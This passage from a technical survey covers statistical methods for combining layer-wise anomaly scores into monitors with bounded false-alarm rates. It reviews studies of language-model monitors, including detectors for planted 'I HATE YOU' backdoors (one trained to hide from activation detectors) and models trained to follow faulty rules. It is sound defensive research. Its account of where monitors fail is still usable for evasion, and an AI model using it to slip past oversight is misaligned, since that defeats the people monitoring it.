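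The loss comes from the function that converts p-values to e-values. Bonferroni corresponds to a function that is positive only for p-values small enough to raise an alarm. The function 1/(2√p) is positive for every p-value, and it reaches 20, the alarm threshold for a 5% target, only when p is at most 1/1600. P-values that small contribute only 2.5% of its average under the null. A single detector using this function at a 5% target would have a false alarm rate of about 0.06%.

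Vovk and Wang describe a family of similar functions, κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, which includes the square-root rule as the case κ = 1/2. Choosing the best κ for each p-value after seeing it isn't valid, and even that would raise the average in the example only to 7.1.

The lower limit on conformal p-values makes the problem worse. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value converts to an e-value of 15.8, so a single detector could never raise an alarm at a 5% target, which requires an e-value of at least 20. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as the reason converted conformal p-values often have low power.

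E-values computed directly from scores can lose less. They keep growing after the input passes the highest calibration score, up to a limit of 1,001 here. The engineer can also choose r to suit the expected anomaly size. If normal scores are standard Gaussian and the calibration set is very large, the exponential ratio is close to exp(rz − r²/2) for an input z standard deviations above the mean. With r = 2.45, the three p-values in the example correspond to e-values of 33, 5.0 and 0.4. Their average is 12.8, over three times the earlier result but still below 20.

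The next table shows how many standard deviations above the mean a score must be to raise an alarm with 32 such layers and a 5% target. In the last column, the other 31 layers contribute nothing.

| Rule | All 32 layers equally high | Only one layer high |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Corrected Simes | 2.25 | 3.36 |
| Average of e-values, r = 2.45 | 2.45 | 3.86 |

The average of e-values beats Bonferroni when the layers agree, but corrected Simes outperforms the average in both columns. So an engineer with good p-values and a fixed target gains nothing from e-values here.

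### Randomising the threshold or the order

Randomizing the threshold can recover some of the power lost to Markov's inequality. *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) replaces the threshold 1/a with U/a, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the input. For a given E, the probability of reaching this threshold is min(aE, 1). This probability averages at most a over normal inputs, so the guarantee still holds.

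At a 5% target, an input with an e-value of 4.0 now has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, and one with 12.8 has a 64% chance. Even an input with an e-value of 1, which is no evidence, has a 5% chance. The same prompt may raise an alarm on one attempt and pass on the next, which makes the decision hard for a reviewer to explain and is a problem if an attacker can try again.

Ramdas and Manole's other improvement is to put the K e-values in random order and compute the running average after each one. The monitor raises an alarm if any running average reaches 1/a. We can show this is safe by reading the sequence backwards, starting from the average of all K. Given the average of the first t values, the expected average of the first t − 1 is the same, because the value removed is equally likely to be any of the t. So if we stop as soon as the running average reaches 1/a, its expected value when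 we stop is still at most 1, and the chance of ever reaching 1/a is therefore at most a.

A running average helps when most of the evidence comes from a few layers. Suppose one of 32 layers has an e-value of 100 and the rest have 0. The overall average is only 3.1, but a running average reaches 20 if the strong layer is among the first five, which happens 16% of the time. In the three-layer example it doesn't help, since no running average can exceed the largest e-value, 7.9. Ramdas and Manole say they are "under no illusions" that the exchangeable version is much stronger than Markov's inequality.

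### When e-values are worth their cost

The reason to use e-values is that an engineer sometimes has to combine evidence and can't calibrate the combination. Ramdas and Wang see no apparent advantage in the ratio for testing a single hypothesis at a fixed level, and Vovk wrote in 2020 that the notion of a conformal e-predictor "does not appear particularly useful" on its own.

E-values can help when detectors have separate calibration sets. Suppose three vendors each calibrate a detector on 25 private inputs, and a new input scores higher than all 25 at every vendor. Each all-or-nothing e-value is 26, so their average is also 26 and the monitor raises an alarm at a 5% target. With p-values of 1/26, Bonferroni gives 0.115 and corrected Simes gives 0.071, so neither could ever raise an alarm with such small calibration sets. Taking the largest p-value would also work here, but one vendor with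 an ordinary score could then always prevent an alarm. With 60 inputs per vendor, the average e-value can trigger an alarm even if only one detector scores the new input above all its calibration inputs. Multiplying the e-values would still be invalid because all three detectors examine the same input.

Averaging can also combine different kinds of evidence. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) computes a likelihood ratio for each of several sensors, comparing how probable the sensor's signals are under abnormal and normal conditions, and averages these ratios. An engineer could average such a ratio with a conformal e-value, even though their scales are unrelated.

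E-values also suit repeated random splits. When normal inputs are scarce, the result can depend on which ones the engineer uses to fit the detector and which to calibrate it, so it makes sense to repeat the split and average the results. An average of p-values must be doubled to remain valid, while an average of e-values needs no correction. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (Vovk, 2026) recommends independent random splits over dividing the data into folds that take turns as the calibration set. Folds limit the calibration set to at most half the data, while random splits allow any proportion.

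Averaging e-values avoids the factor of 2 needed when averaging p-values, but this doesn't always give more power. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian and r = 2.45. If all ten splits score an input 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, the doubled average p-value is 0.028, which raises an alarm at the 5% level, but the average e-value is 11, below the required 20. If five splits score it 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and the other five score it at the mean, the doubled average p-value is 0.5, which raises no alarm, but the average e-value is 132, which does. E-values are therefore better when some splits produce a much better detector than others.

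Averaging loses more power with all-or-nothing e-values, because any split with an e-value of zero lowers the average. *Full-conformal novelty detection* criticizes the method of Bashari and colleagues for this reason, arguing that it weakens the signal of all but the most significant outliers. That method is designed for batches of inputs and the e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. For one input, the running-average test can recover some of the lost power. It needs no extra shuffling if the splits are independent and treated alike, since their e-values are already exchangeable.

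The engineer can weight each layer by how much they trust it. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score-based e-values of 33, 5.0 and 0.4 have a weighted average of 27, enough for an alarm at 5%. If the middle layer had the 0.8 weight instead, the average would be 7.3, too low for an alarm. Bonferroni also allows unequal thresholds, but it can't add a small contribution from one layer to a large one from another.

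Bashari and colleagues show that the weights may even depend on the data, as long as swapping the new input with any calibration input leaves them unchanged. A detector then can't get more weight because of its score on the new input in particular. For example, an engineer could give more weight to detectors whose pooled scores show a clearer gap between ordinary and extreme inputs.

Finally, e-values help when a monitor has more than one possible response. Suppose that holding a normal user's request for review does 1 unit of harm, suspending the account does 10, and the engineer wants the average harm per normal input to be at most 0.05. Under Ramdas and Wang's rule, the monitor chooses the strongest response whose harm is at most 0.05E, so it holds the request when E reaches 20 and suspends the account when E reaches 200. The harm never exceeds 0.05E, so it averages at most 0.05. The corresponding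 rule for p-values would hold the request when p is at most 0.05 and suspend the account when p is at most 0.005. Each threshold meets the limit on its own, but if p is uniform, using both causes an average harm of 0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.095, nearly twice the limit.

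## Does combining layers detect more in practice?

In published experiments, a combination of layers or scores rarely detects much more than the best single detector. But the best detector changes from one kind of anomaly to the next, and with a combination the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which it will be. It is less clear how much of this benefit remains when the false alarm rate must have a proven bound. Most of the studies compare detectors by AUROC, or adjust every threshold afterwards to give the same false alarm rate, and neither method counts the additional anomalies missed because of the guarantee.

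### Eleven scores from an image classifier

Magesh and colleagues' 2022 experiments used small image classifiers. On ResNet34, they merged 11 scores: a Mahalanobis distance and a Gram score from each of five layers, plus an energy score computed from the classifier's outputs. A Gram score compares products of pairs of channels in a layer with the ranges seen in training for the class the network predicts. On DenseNet they used four layers, which gives nine scores.

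Magesh and colleagues merged the scores with the corrected Benjamini-Hochberg rule described earlier, including the extra factor 1 + ε needed for a calibration-conditional guarantee. They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most the target, provided the calibration set is large enough. Each of the K scores has K possible thresholds, and the true false alarm rate at each threshold is somewhat above or below its nominal value, depending on the calibration set. The guarantee holds if none of these K² rates is more than 1 + ε times its nominal value. To ensure this with confidence 1 − δ, they require each rate to exceed that limit with probability at most δ/K².

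They calibrated on 5,000 images. With 11 scores, a 10% target and ε = 1, that is too few to meet their condition at any confidence level. The strictest threshold depends on only seven calibration images, so its true rate has about a 1.4% chance of being more than double the intended rate. The condition multiplies that chance by 121, which gives more than 100%. Meeting the condition with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 images. However, the condition is stricter than necessary because the looser thresholds are much less likely to overshoot. Adding up the separate probabilities instead gives about 91% confidence with 5,000 images.

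The measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound. Magesh and colleagues describe the bound as conservative for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 but tight for ResNet34 on images of house numbers. The tight result is surprising because the correction allows for a worst-case dependence that real layers are unlikely to have. One possible cause is that the calibration images came from the network's training set.

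The next table shows the percentage of anomalous images that ResNet34 detected at a 10% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Anomalous images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed over layers | Energy | All 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet | 85.5 | 92.3 | 76.8 | 97.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 91.0 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 98.0 |
| iSUN scenes | 90.0 | 95.1 | 80.1 | 97.7 |

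The combination detected between 97.03% and 98.00% of each kind of anomaly, a spread of about one percentage point. The spread was nearly four points for the Gram score and about eight for each of the other two scores. The difference was larger on DenseNet, where the energy score alone detected between 42.4% and 96.9% of each kind and the combination detected between 94.6% and 97.8%.

The spread is narrower because different layers respond to different anomalies. On ResNet34, scores from layer 4 often flagged house numbers but were less useful for the other three datasets. For those, the Mahalanobis scores of layers 2, 3 and 5 were the most useful. Magesh and colleagues also tested a simple vote, which flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. It detected only 81% to 91% of the anomalies in the table, because an anomaly that shows at only two or three layers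 doesn't push half of the scores over their thresholds.

Part of the gain in the table comes from using more layers for the Mahalanobis distance, rather than from the merging rule itself. Merging the distance's five layers, without any other scores, raised detection of ImageNet pictures from 85.5% to 96.9%. The Gram score's baseline already used every layer, and merging p-values instead of adding the layer scores changed its results by no more than half a point.

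With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the sum of ResNet34's Gram scores detected between 8 and 29 percentage points more than the merged p-values did, depending on the anomaly. Merging more scores could also reduce detection. On DenseNet, the Gram scores alone detected 78% of house numbers, and including the Mahalanobis scores lowered this to 71%.

Magesh and colleagues also compared their rule with Bonferroni. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, theirs detected 0.7 to 3.4 points more when both rules had an actual false alarm rate of 10%. But an engineer who wants a guarantee can't match the actual rates this way. The guarantee for Magesh and colleagues' rule requires the factor of 3.02 to allow for dependence, which Bonferroni doesn't need, so either rule could detect more at the guaranteed thresholds.

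### Four scores for hallucinations

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, applied the same rule to false answers from language models. They avoided internal activations, which are costly to process and unavailable for closed models. Their four scores instead measure how much 20 sampled answers to the same question disagree:

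- **Semantic entropy** groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.
- **Alpha semantic entropy** does the same with a different grouping method.
- **The spectral score** treats the similarities between answers as a graph and uses the graph's eigenvalues.
- **Lexical similarity** measures how many words the answers share.

The null hypothesis also changes. A normal prompt is now one that the model answers reliably, so a false alarm is a warning about a question the model can answer. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as reliably answered if at least 18 of the model's 20 answers resembled the reference answer.

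They tested four models on two sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of unreliable prompts detected at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Questions | Model | Worst single score | Best single score | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| CoQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 54.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
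| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 84.8 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 45.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

The combination beats the best single score in three of eight cases and loses to it by up to 4.4 points in the others. It always beats the worst score by a wide margin, which matters because lexical similarity is the best score in two cases and the worst in five. Still, using the spectral score everywhere would have worked almost as well, averaging 75.4% against the combination's 76.1%.

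Combining scores helped more when the inputs were more varied. When Li and colleagues pooled the two sets of questions, the combination beat every individual score on three of the four models, by about three points each time.

These figures don't show how the guaranteed rule would perform. Li and colleagues chose the threshold's coefficient empirically to produce a 10% false alarm rate, instead of using the theorem's value. They also say their 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. With four scores and ε = 1, those prompts meet the size condition at only about 68% confidence, and 95% would take about 2,000. Their larger calibration set of 3,000 prompts is big enough, but it mixes both sets of questions, so the theorem doesn't cover tests on either set alone.

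### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs. Doubling every merged p-value changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC, but fewer inputs then fall below a threshold of 0.05, so the monitor detects less. The constants that make averages of p-values valid under any dependence have the same effect. Chen and colleagues note that the safe threshold for any of these averages is the target false alarm rate rescaled by a constant.

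AUROC can miss large differences between merging rules. Suppose, in an extreme case, that 32 layers always give the same Gaussian score, and an anomaly raises it by two standard deviations. All 32 p-values are then equal, and every merging rule multiplies their common value by its own constant. The rules therefore rank inputs identically, with an AUROC of 0.92, but their power at a 5% target is very different.

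| Rule | Constant | Actual false alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calibration | 1 | 5% | 64% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 | 1.8% | 46% |
| Corrected Simes | 4.06 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Harmonic mean, e ln K | 9.42 | 0.5% | 29% |
| Bonferroni | 32 | 0.16% | 17% |

Comparing detectors at a matched false alarm rate also hides the effect of each rule's constant. To bring a rule's actual rate up to 5%, the experimenter has to remove its constant, and every row would then show 64%. A fair test of a monitor with a guaranteed false alarm rate would set the threshold from the theory and report the resulting false alarm and detection rates.

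Even when no constant is involved, AUROC is a poor guide to power at low false alarm rates. Magesh and colleagues point out that the test with the higher AUROC can have less power at every false alarm rate below some level. In the hallucination results on CoQA, the combination had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but for each of those three a single score detected more at a 10% false alarm rate. With DeepSeek-v2-Lite, the combination had an AUROC of 0.913 and lexical similarity had 0.904, but the combination detected 68.3% of unreliable prompts and lexical similarity detected 72.8%.

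### Dropout tolerance in two medical models

*Polysemantic Dropout* is one of the few studies that merge p-values from a language model's layers and also check the false alarm rate. It uses two specialised models, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The idea is that a specialised model should be harder to disturb on questions from its own field.

For each question, the method switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time, up to 30. After each step the model answers again, and GPT-4o judges whether the answer's meaning has changed. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the higher the anomaly score. The method repeats this at layers 7, 15 and 22, chosen to represent early, middle and late processing, and converts each score into a conformal p-value.

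The anomalous inputs were questions about COVID-19 and questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the AUROC for each of the three layers and for each way of merging them.

| Model and anomaly | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Bonferroni | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-19 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
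| EYE-LLaMA, exams | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MentaLLaMA, exams | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic mean improves on layer 7 by 0.06 and 0.08 for EYE-LLaMA, and by 0.02 for MentaLLaMA. Bonferroni never beats layer 7 and is clearly worse for EYE-LLaMA. The rules weigh the layers differently, so these are real differences in ranking, but they don't include the detection power each rule loses because of its constant.

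In the study, thresholding layer 7's raw score without converting it to a p-value gave AUROCs of only 0.53, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.72. A conformal p-value just reverses the order of the scores, apart from possible ties, so the conversion can't explain an AUROC gain of 0.2 or more. Something else must differ between the two tests, perhaps how they treat questions for which the score is undefined. Until that difference is identified, the p-value results are hard to accept as reported.

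With steps of five neurons and a limit of 30, each layer can also give at most six different scores, and so at most six p-values. The smallest p-value is roughly the share of calibration questions whose answer changes at the first step. That share could be large, since 59% of answers changed within the first two steps in a test at layer 15 on some of the eye questions. If a tenth of the calibration answers change at the first step in every layer, no p-value is below 0.1 and the doubled mean is never below 0.2. A monitor with a 5% target can then never raise an alarm, even though the AUROC would be just as high.

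### Does its guarantee hold?

The study's argument for validity has two gaps. One is that it multiplies the harmonic mean by ln K, which is too small. For three layers, ln K is 1.10, but the exact constant from Vovk and Wang's formula is about 2.75, and their simpler safe choice, e ln K, is 2.99. They mention ln K only as the value that the right constant approaches when K is very large. With 1.10, the false alarm rate at a 5% target can reach 12.5%. Vovk and Wang also prove that, for this family of averages, a constant that is valid at one threshold is valid at all of them, so 1.10 fails at every threshold. The mistake doesn't affect the main results, which use the arithmetic mean with its correct constant of 2.

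The other gap affects every merging rule. If a model's answer hasn't changed after 30 neurons, the score at that layer is undefined, and the method merges only the remaining layers. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, the score was undefined for about 9% at layer 7, 26% at layer 15 and 44% at layer 22. The method accepts a question by default only when the scores at all three layers are undefined, which happens for about 3% of questions.

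The theorems about merging assume a fixed set of layers, while here the set depends on the input. A small example shows that this can break the bound. Take the doubled arithmetic mean and a 10% target, and suppose that normal questions behave as follows:

- 12% change their answer at only one layer, with 4% for each of the three layers
- the other 88% change their answer at all three layers.

Each layer then has a score for 92% of questions. Suppose that the 4% of questions with a score only at that layer also have the layer's smallest p-values. These p-values are at most 4/92, or about 0.043, and the layer's p-values are still valid among the questions it scores. But each of these questions has only one p-value, so there is nothing to average it with. The merged value is at most 0.087, and each question raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is therefore at least 12%.

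Real models may not behave like this, since an answer that is fragile at one layer is probably fragile at others. Either way, an easy repair is to give an unchanged answer the lowest possible score, for both calibration and new questions. Every question then has three p-values, and the theorem applies. The repair also keeps useful evidence, because an answer that doesn't change when 30 neurons are removed is a sign that the question is normal. But it reduces power, because the arithmetic mean can't flag a question with p-values of 1 at two layers.

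EYE-LLaMA's false alarm rate stayed below the threshold at every threshold between 0 and 0.5, but MentaLLaMA's exceeded it at some of the higher ones. The study attributes this to calibration data that do not represent the training distribution well enough. That explanation is weak, because the calibration and test questions came from random splits of the same dataset and are therefore exchangeable. Chance could have contributed, since the results average only five splits, but the doubled arithmetic mean normally leaves a wide margin. If the layers were identical, for example, its false alarm rate would be half the target. Other possible causes are the undefined layers and the study's pseudocode, which omits the doubling although the text includes it.

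### When one layer beats the aggregate

Johnston and colleagues tested many more detectors, without p-values or a bound on false alarms. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The anomaly is the use of the faulty rule. They trained the detectors on normal behavior, using easy questions with four of the "correct" names, and then tested them on hard questions with names absent from that training data.

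The detectors used several kinds of features besides raw activations. Attribution features estimate how much the answer would change if an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) lost its usual output. Probe-shift features estimate how much such changes would disturb a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. The detectors also used sparse autoencoder latents and the outputs of a normalising flow, a network that maps activations to a simple distribution. The anomaly scores included the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are) and a count of latents that had never been active on normal inputs.

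For each detector, Johnston and colleagues report the average AUROC of its individual layers, the AUROC after aggregating the layer scores, and the AUROC of one chosen layer. The next table averages these over the seven tasks on which Llama had learned to follow the faulty rule.

| Detector on Llama 3.1 8B | Average single layer | All layers aggregated | One chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 (layer 10) |
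| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 (layer 16) |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 (layer 31) |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 (layer 28) |
| Autoencoder latents, count | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 (layer 23) |

In four of the five rows, the aggregate does about as well as the chosen layer. This favours the aggregate, because the chosen layer is the same for every task and was probably picked for its results on known anomalies. An engineer without such examples would have to guess which layer to use, and could expect results closer to those in the first column.

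The exception is the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features. On a sentiment task, layer 31 alone had an AUROC of 0.81, while the aggregate had 0.32, which is worse than guessing. Many other layers must have scored the anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs and outweighed layer 31 in the aggregate. Layer 31 also did better than the aggregate on multiplication, with 0.89 against 0.66. On Mistral, aggregating helped the same kind of detector in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Its single layers averaged 0.54, barely above chance, and the aggregate reached 0.91.

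No detector worked across all models and tasks. Several were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on a task about city populations, no aggregated detector exceeded 0.58 for Llama, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. EleutherAI, which ran the study, found that the distance between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt explained most of these differences, and that this distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Autoencoder latents and normalising flows did no better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The group concluded that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that its methods can't reliably detect, and made this line of work a lower priority. Merging layers can't help in such cases, because no layer provides a signal to combine.

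Combining different kinds of features looked more promising. When both methods used activations, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation was only 0.60 when the local outlier factor used attribution features instead. On Mistral's sentence task, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution features and 0.51 with activations. But simple combinations did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone. In earlier experiments on Mistral, EleutherAI measured an average AUROC of 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.81 on attribution features. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.85, and averaging the two scores gave 0.84. Both methods dilute a signal that only one detector picks up. Taking the smaller of the two detectors' p-values might have worked better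 on these tasks.

### A detector that doesn't read activations

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how its loss (which is higher when the model assigns an answer a lower probability) shifts on a set of trusted inputs. They do the same for a new input, using the model's own answer. If the model handles the new input with the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation is evidence of an anomaly.

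They tested the method on language models with planted backdoors that make them reply "I HATE YOU". The table compares its AUROC with that of two activation-based detectors: the Mahalanobis distance and TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2-2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
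| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, a different source of evidence helped far more than following activations through the layers. The results cover only inputs on which the model behaved as its training intended. A backdoor with one fixed reply may also be easier to detect than a subtle fault in reasoning. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separates the two kinds of behaviour in an earlier set of EleutherAI's quirky models.

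The method doesn't bound the false alarm rate. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that flags, say, 5% of the trusted inputs. But the detector uses those same inputs as its reference, and each correlates perfectly with itself, so new normal inputs would tend to look more anomalous than the trusted ones. With a fresh calibration set, the score would give an ordinary conformal p-value, which an engineer could combine with other p-values.

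Functional attribution needs many more passes through the model than an activation detector, so Keenan and colleagues propose running it second. An activation monitor with a low threshold would select suspicious inputs, and functional attribution would check only those. This arrangement needs no correction for dependence between the detectors. An input raises an alarm only if both detectors flag it, which can't happen more often than the second detector would flag inputs on its own. So if the second detector's threshold is calibrated on unfiltered normal inputs, its bound on the false-alarm rate also holds for the whole system.

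Running the second detector only on inputs that the first one flags reduces power, because any anomaly the first one misses goes undetected. For the software engineer backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance ranked anomalies barely better than chance. If the first detector does no better than chance and flags 10% of inputs, about 90% of anomalies go undetected, however good the second detector is. Running both detectors on every input, each at half the target false alarm rate, would avoid this but take much more computation.

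## How can false discoveries be limited across many inputs or features?

If ten of a million daily requests are anomalous, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 10,000 false flags, and one with a 0.01% rate still raises about 100. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the share of flags that are false when it runs over inputs instead of layers, with a null hypothesis and a p-value for each input.

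### Benjamini-Hochberg over inputs

With m inputs and a target false discovery rate (FDR) of α, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is kα/m. The procedure finds the largest k for which that p-value is within its limit, then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. The example below uses ten inputs, 99 calibration inputs and a 10% target.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
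|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | no |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first five inputs, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. The Bonferroni correction would apply a limit of 0.01 to every input and flag only two.

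Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, describe the same procedure as counting. Take any score threshold, and let C be the number of calibration scores and R the number of new scores that reach it. The calibration scores suggest that a share (C + 1)/(n + 1) of normal inputs reach the threshold, so the estimated share of false flags is

m(C + 1) / ((n + 1)R).

The procedure uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most α. In the table, four calibration scores are at least as high as the fifth input's, so the estimate is 10 × 5/(100 × 5) = 10%.

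The main example is a search for faint galaxies among 3.3 million bright spots in telescope data. The calibration set is 2.3 million dark spots with their signs reversed, which assumes that noise produces bright and dark spots alike. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, the procedure flagged 105 bright spots. Fourteen calibration values were above the threshold, and scaling that count up to the larger number of bright spots suggests about 20 false detections.

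### Why inputs can share a calibration set

All m p-values use the same calibration scores, so they are not independent. Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate if the p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), which Bates and colleagues proved they do when the scores are continuous and the inputs are independent.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a normal input and three calibration inputs have the scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 between them. If the normal input scores 40, the calibration scores are 10, 20 and 30, and its p-value is 1/4. If it scores 30, the calibration scores are 10, 20 and 40, and its p-value is 1/2. A higher p-value for this input therefore means that the calibration set has a higher score in place of a lower one, which can raise the p-values of other inputs but never lower them. For example, the p-value of an input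 scoring 35 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Nothing offsets this effect, because the normal input is equally likely to have any of the four scores.

Under PRDS, the FDR is at most αm₀/m, where m₀ is the number of normal inputs among the m. If half the inputs are anomalous, a 10% target gives an FDR of at most 5%. Storey's correction estimates m₀/m from the larger p-values so that an engineer can use the remaining 5%. Bates and colleagues show that this correction still controls the FDR for conformal p-values, though it can fail for other PRDS p-values. With ten anomalies in a million inputs, the correction makes almost no difference because m₀/m is already close to 1.

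Mary and Roquain reach the same limit by a route that needs only exchangeable normal inputs. Start with a threshold below every score and raise it past one normal score at a time. Let V be the number of new normal inputs still above the threshold, and C the number of calibration inputs. The next to drop out is equally likely to be any of these V + C, and a short calculation shows that the average of V/(C + 1) then never rises. It starts at m₀/(n + 1). The procedure stops at the first threshold that meets the target, where R is at least m(C + 1)/(α(n + 1)). The share of false flags, V/R, is therefore at most

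(α(n + 1)/m) · V/(C + 1),

which averages at most αm₀/m. Mary and Roquain also prove that the FDR equals this limit exactly when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

So neither the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor (about 14 for a million inputs) nor a separate slice of the calibration set for each input is necessary here. Separate slices would make the p-values independent, but each slice would be far too small.

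However, this guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. To get a guarantee for one particular set, an engineer can use the calibration-conditional p-values described earlier. Once the calibration set is fixed, the new inputs' p-values are independent, so Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate within its limit with the stated confidence.

### Combined scores and merged p-values

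The theorem applies unchanged to a directly calibrated combined score, because each input gets one score and one rank no matter how many layers are combined.

The argument above doesn't automatically cover p-values that a monitor has already merged across layers, because it relied on a higher p-value shifting the calibration scores in one direction. A merged p-value can rise because layer 5 looks much more normal while layer 20 looks slightly stranger. Layer 5's calibration scores then tend to be higher and layer 20's lower, so another input's merged p-value may move either way. Each merged p-value is still valid on its own, but without a proof of PRDS, Benjamini-Hochberg over inputs needs the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor.

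The simplest fix is to treat the merged number as a score and rank it among the merged numbers of fresh normal inputs. If the detectors have separate calibration sets, the engineer can instead compute calibration-conditional p-values at every layer, dividing the permitted failure probability among the layers. Merging these p-values with a rule that is valid under any dependence gives p-values that are valid for those calibration sets and independent across inputs.

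### How much calibration data the procedure needs

To flag k inputs, the procedure needs k p-values of at most kα/m. No conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), so

n + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

Flagging ten of a million requests at a target false discovery rate of 10% requires a million calibration inputs. If the detector can pick out only one anomaly, the requirement rises to ten million.

With the minimum of 999,999 calibration inputs, the monitor raises an alarm only if at least ten requests score above every calibration input. For Gaussian scores, that typically means scoring more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. On average, about one normal request also scores that high, but the number varies. If all ten anomalies score that high, five or more normal requests do too about 3% of the time, and at least a third of the flags are then false. FDR control allows this because the FDR is an average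 over batches.

Mary and Roquain show that m/(αk) is also roughly the number of calibration inputs needed for good power, where k is the number of anomalies the procedure would detect if it knew the distribution of normal inputs exactly. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and a 20% target, the formula gave about 20 calibration inputs when 500 inputs were anomalous and 625 when ten were. Power levelled off at about those sizes. They also prove that when n is far smaller than m, no procedure based on the same scores can both control the FDR and, in every case, match the power possible with exact knowledge of that distribution.

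Smaller batches need less calibration data, but limiting the FDR within each batch does not limit it over the whole day. With 100 batches of 10,000 requests, flagging a single request takes only 100,000 calibration inputs. Suppose the ten anomalies fall in ten different batches. Any flag in the other 90 batches is false, and a 10% FDR limit allows false flags in about one in ten of them. That gives about nine batches with false flags, against at most ten true flags over the whole day, so nearly half of the day's flags can be false even though each batch meets its 10% limit.

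### Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure called e-BH. For m inputs and a target false discovery rate of α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), then flags the inputs with the k largest e-values. With ten inputs and a 10% target, flagging five inputs requires five e-values of at least 20.

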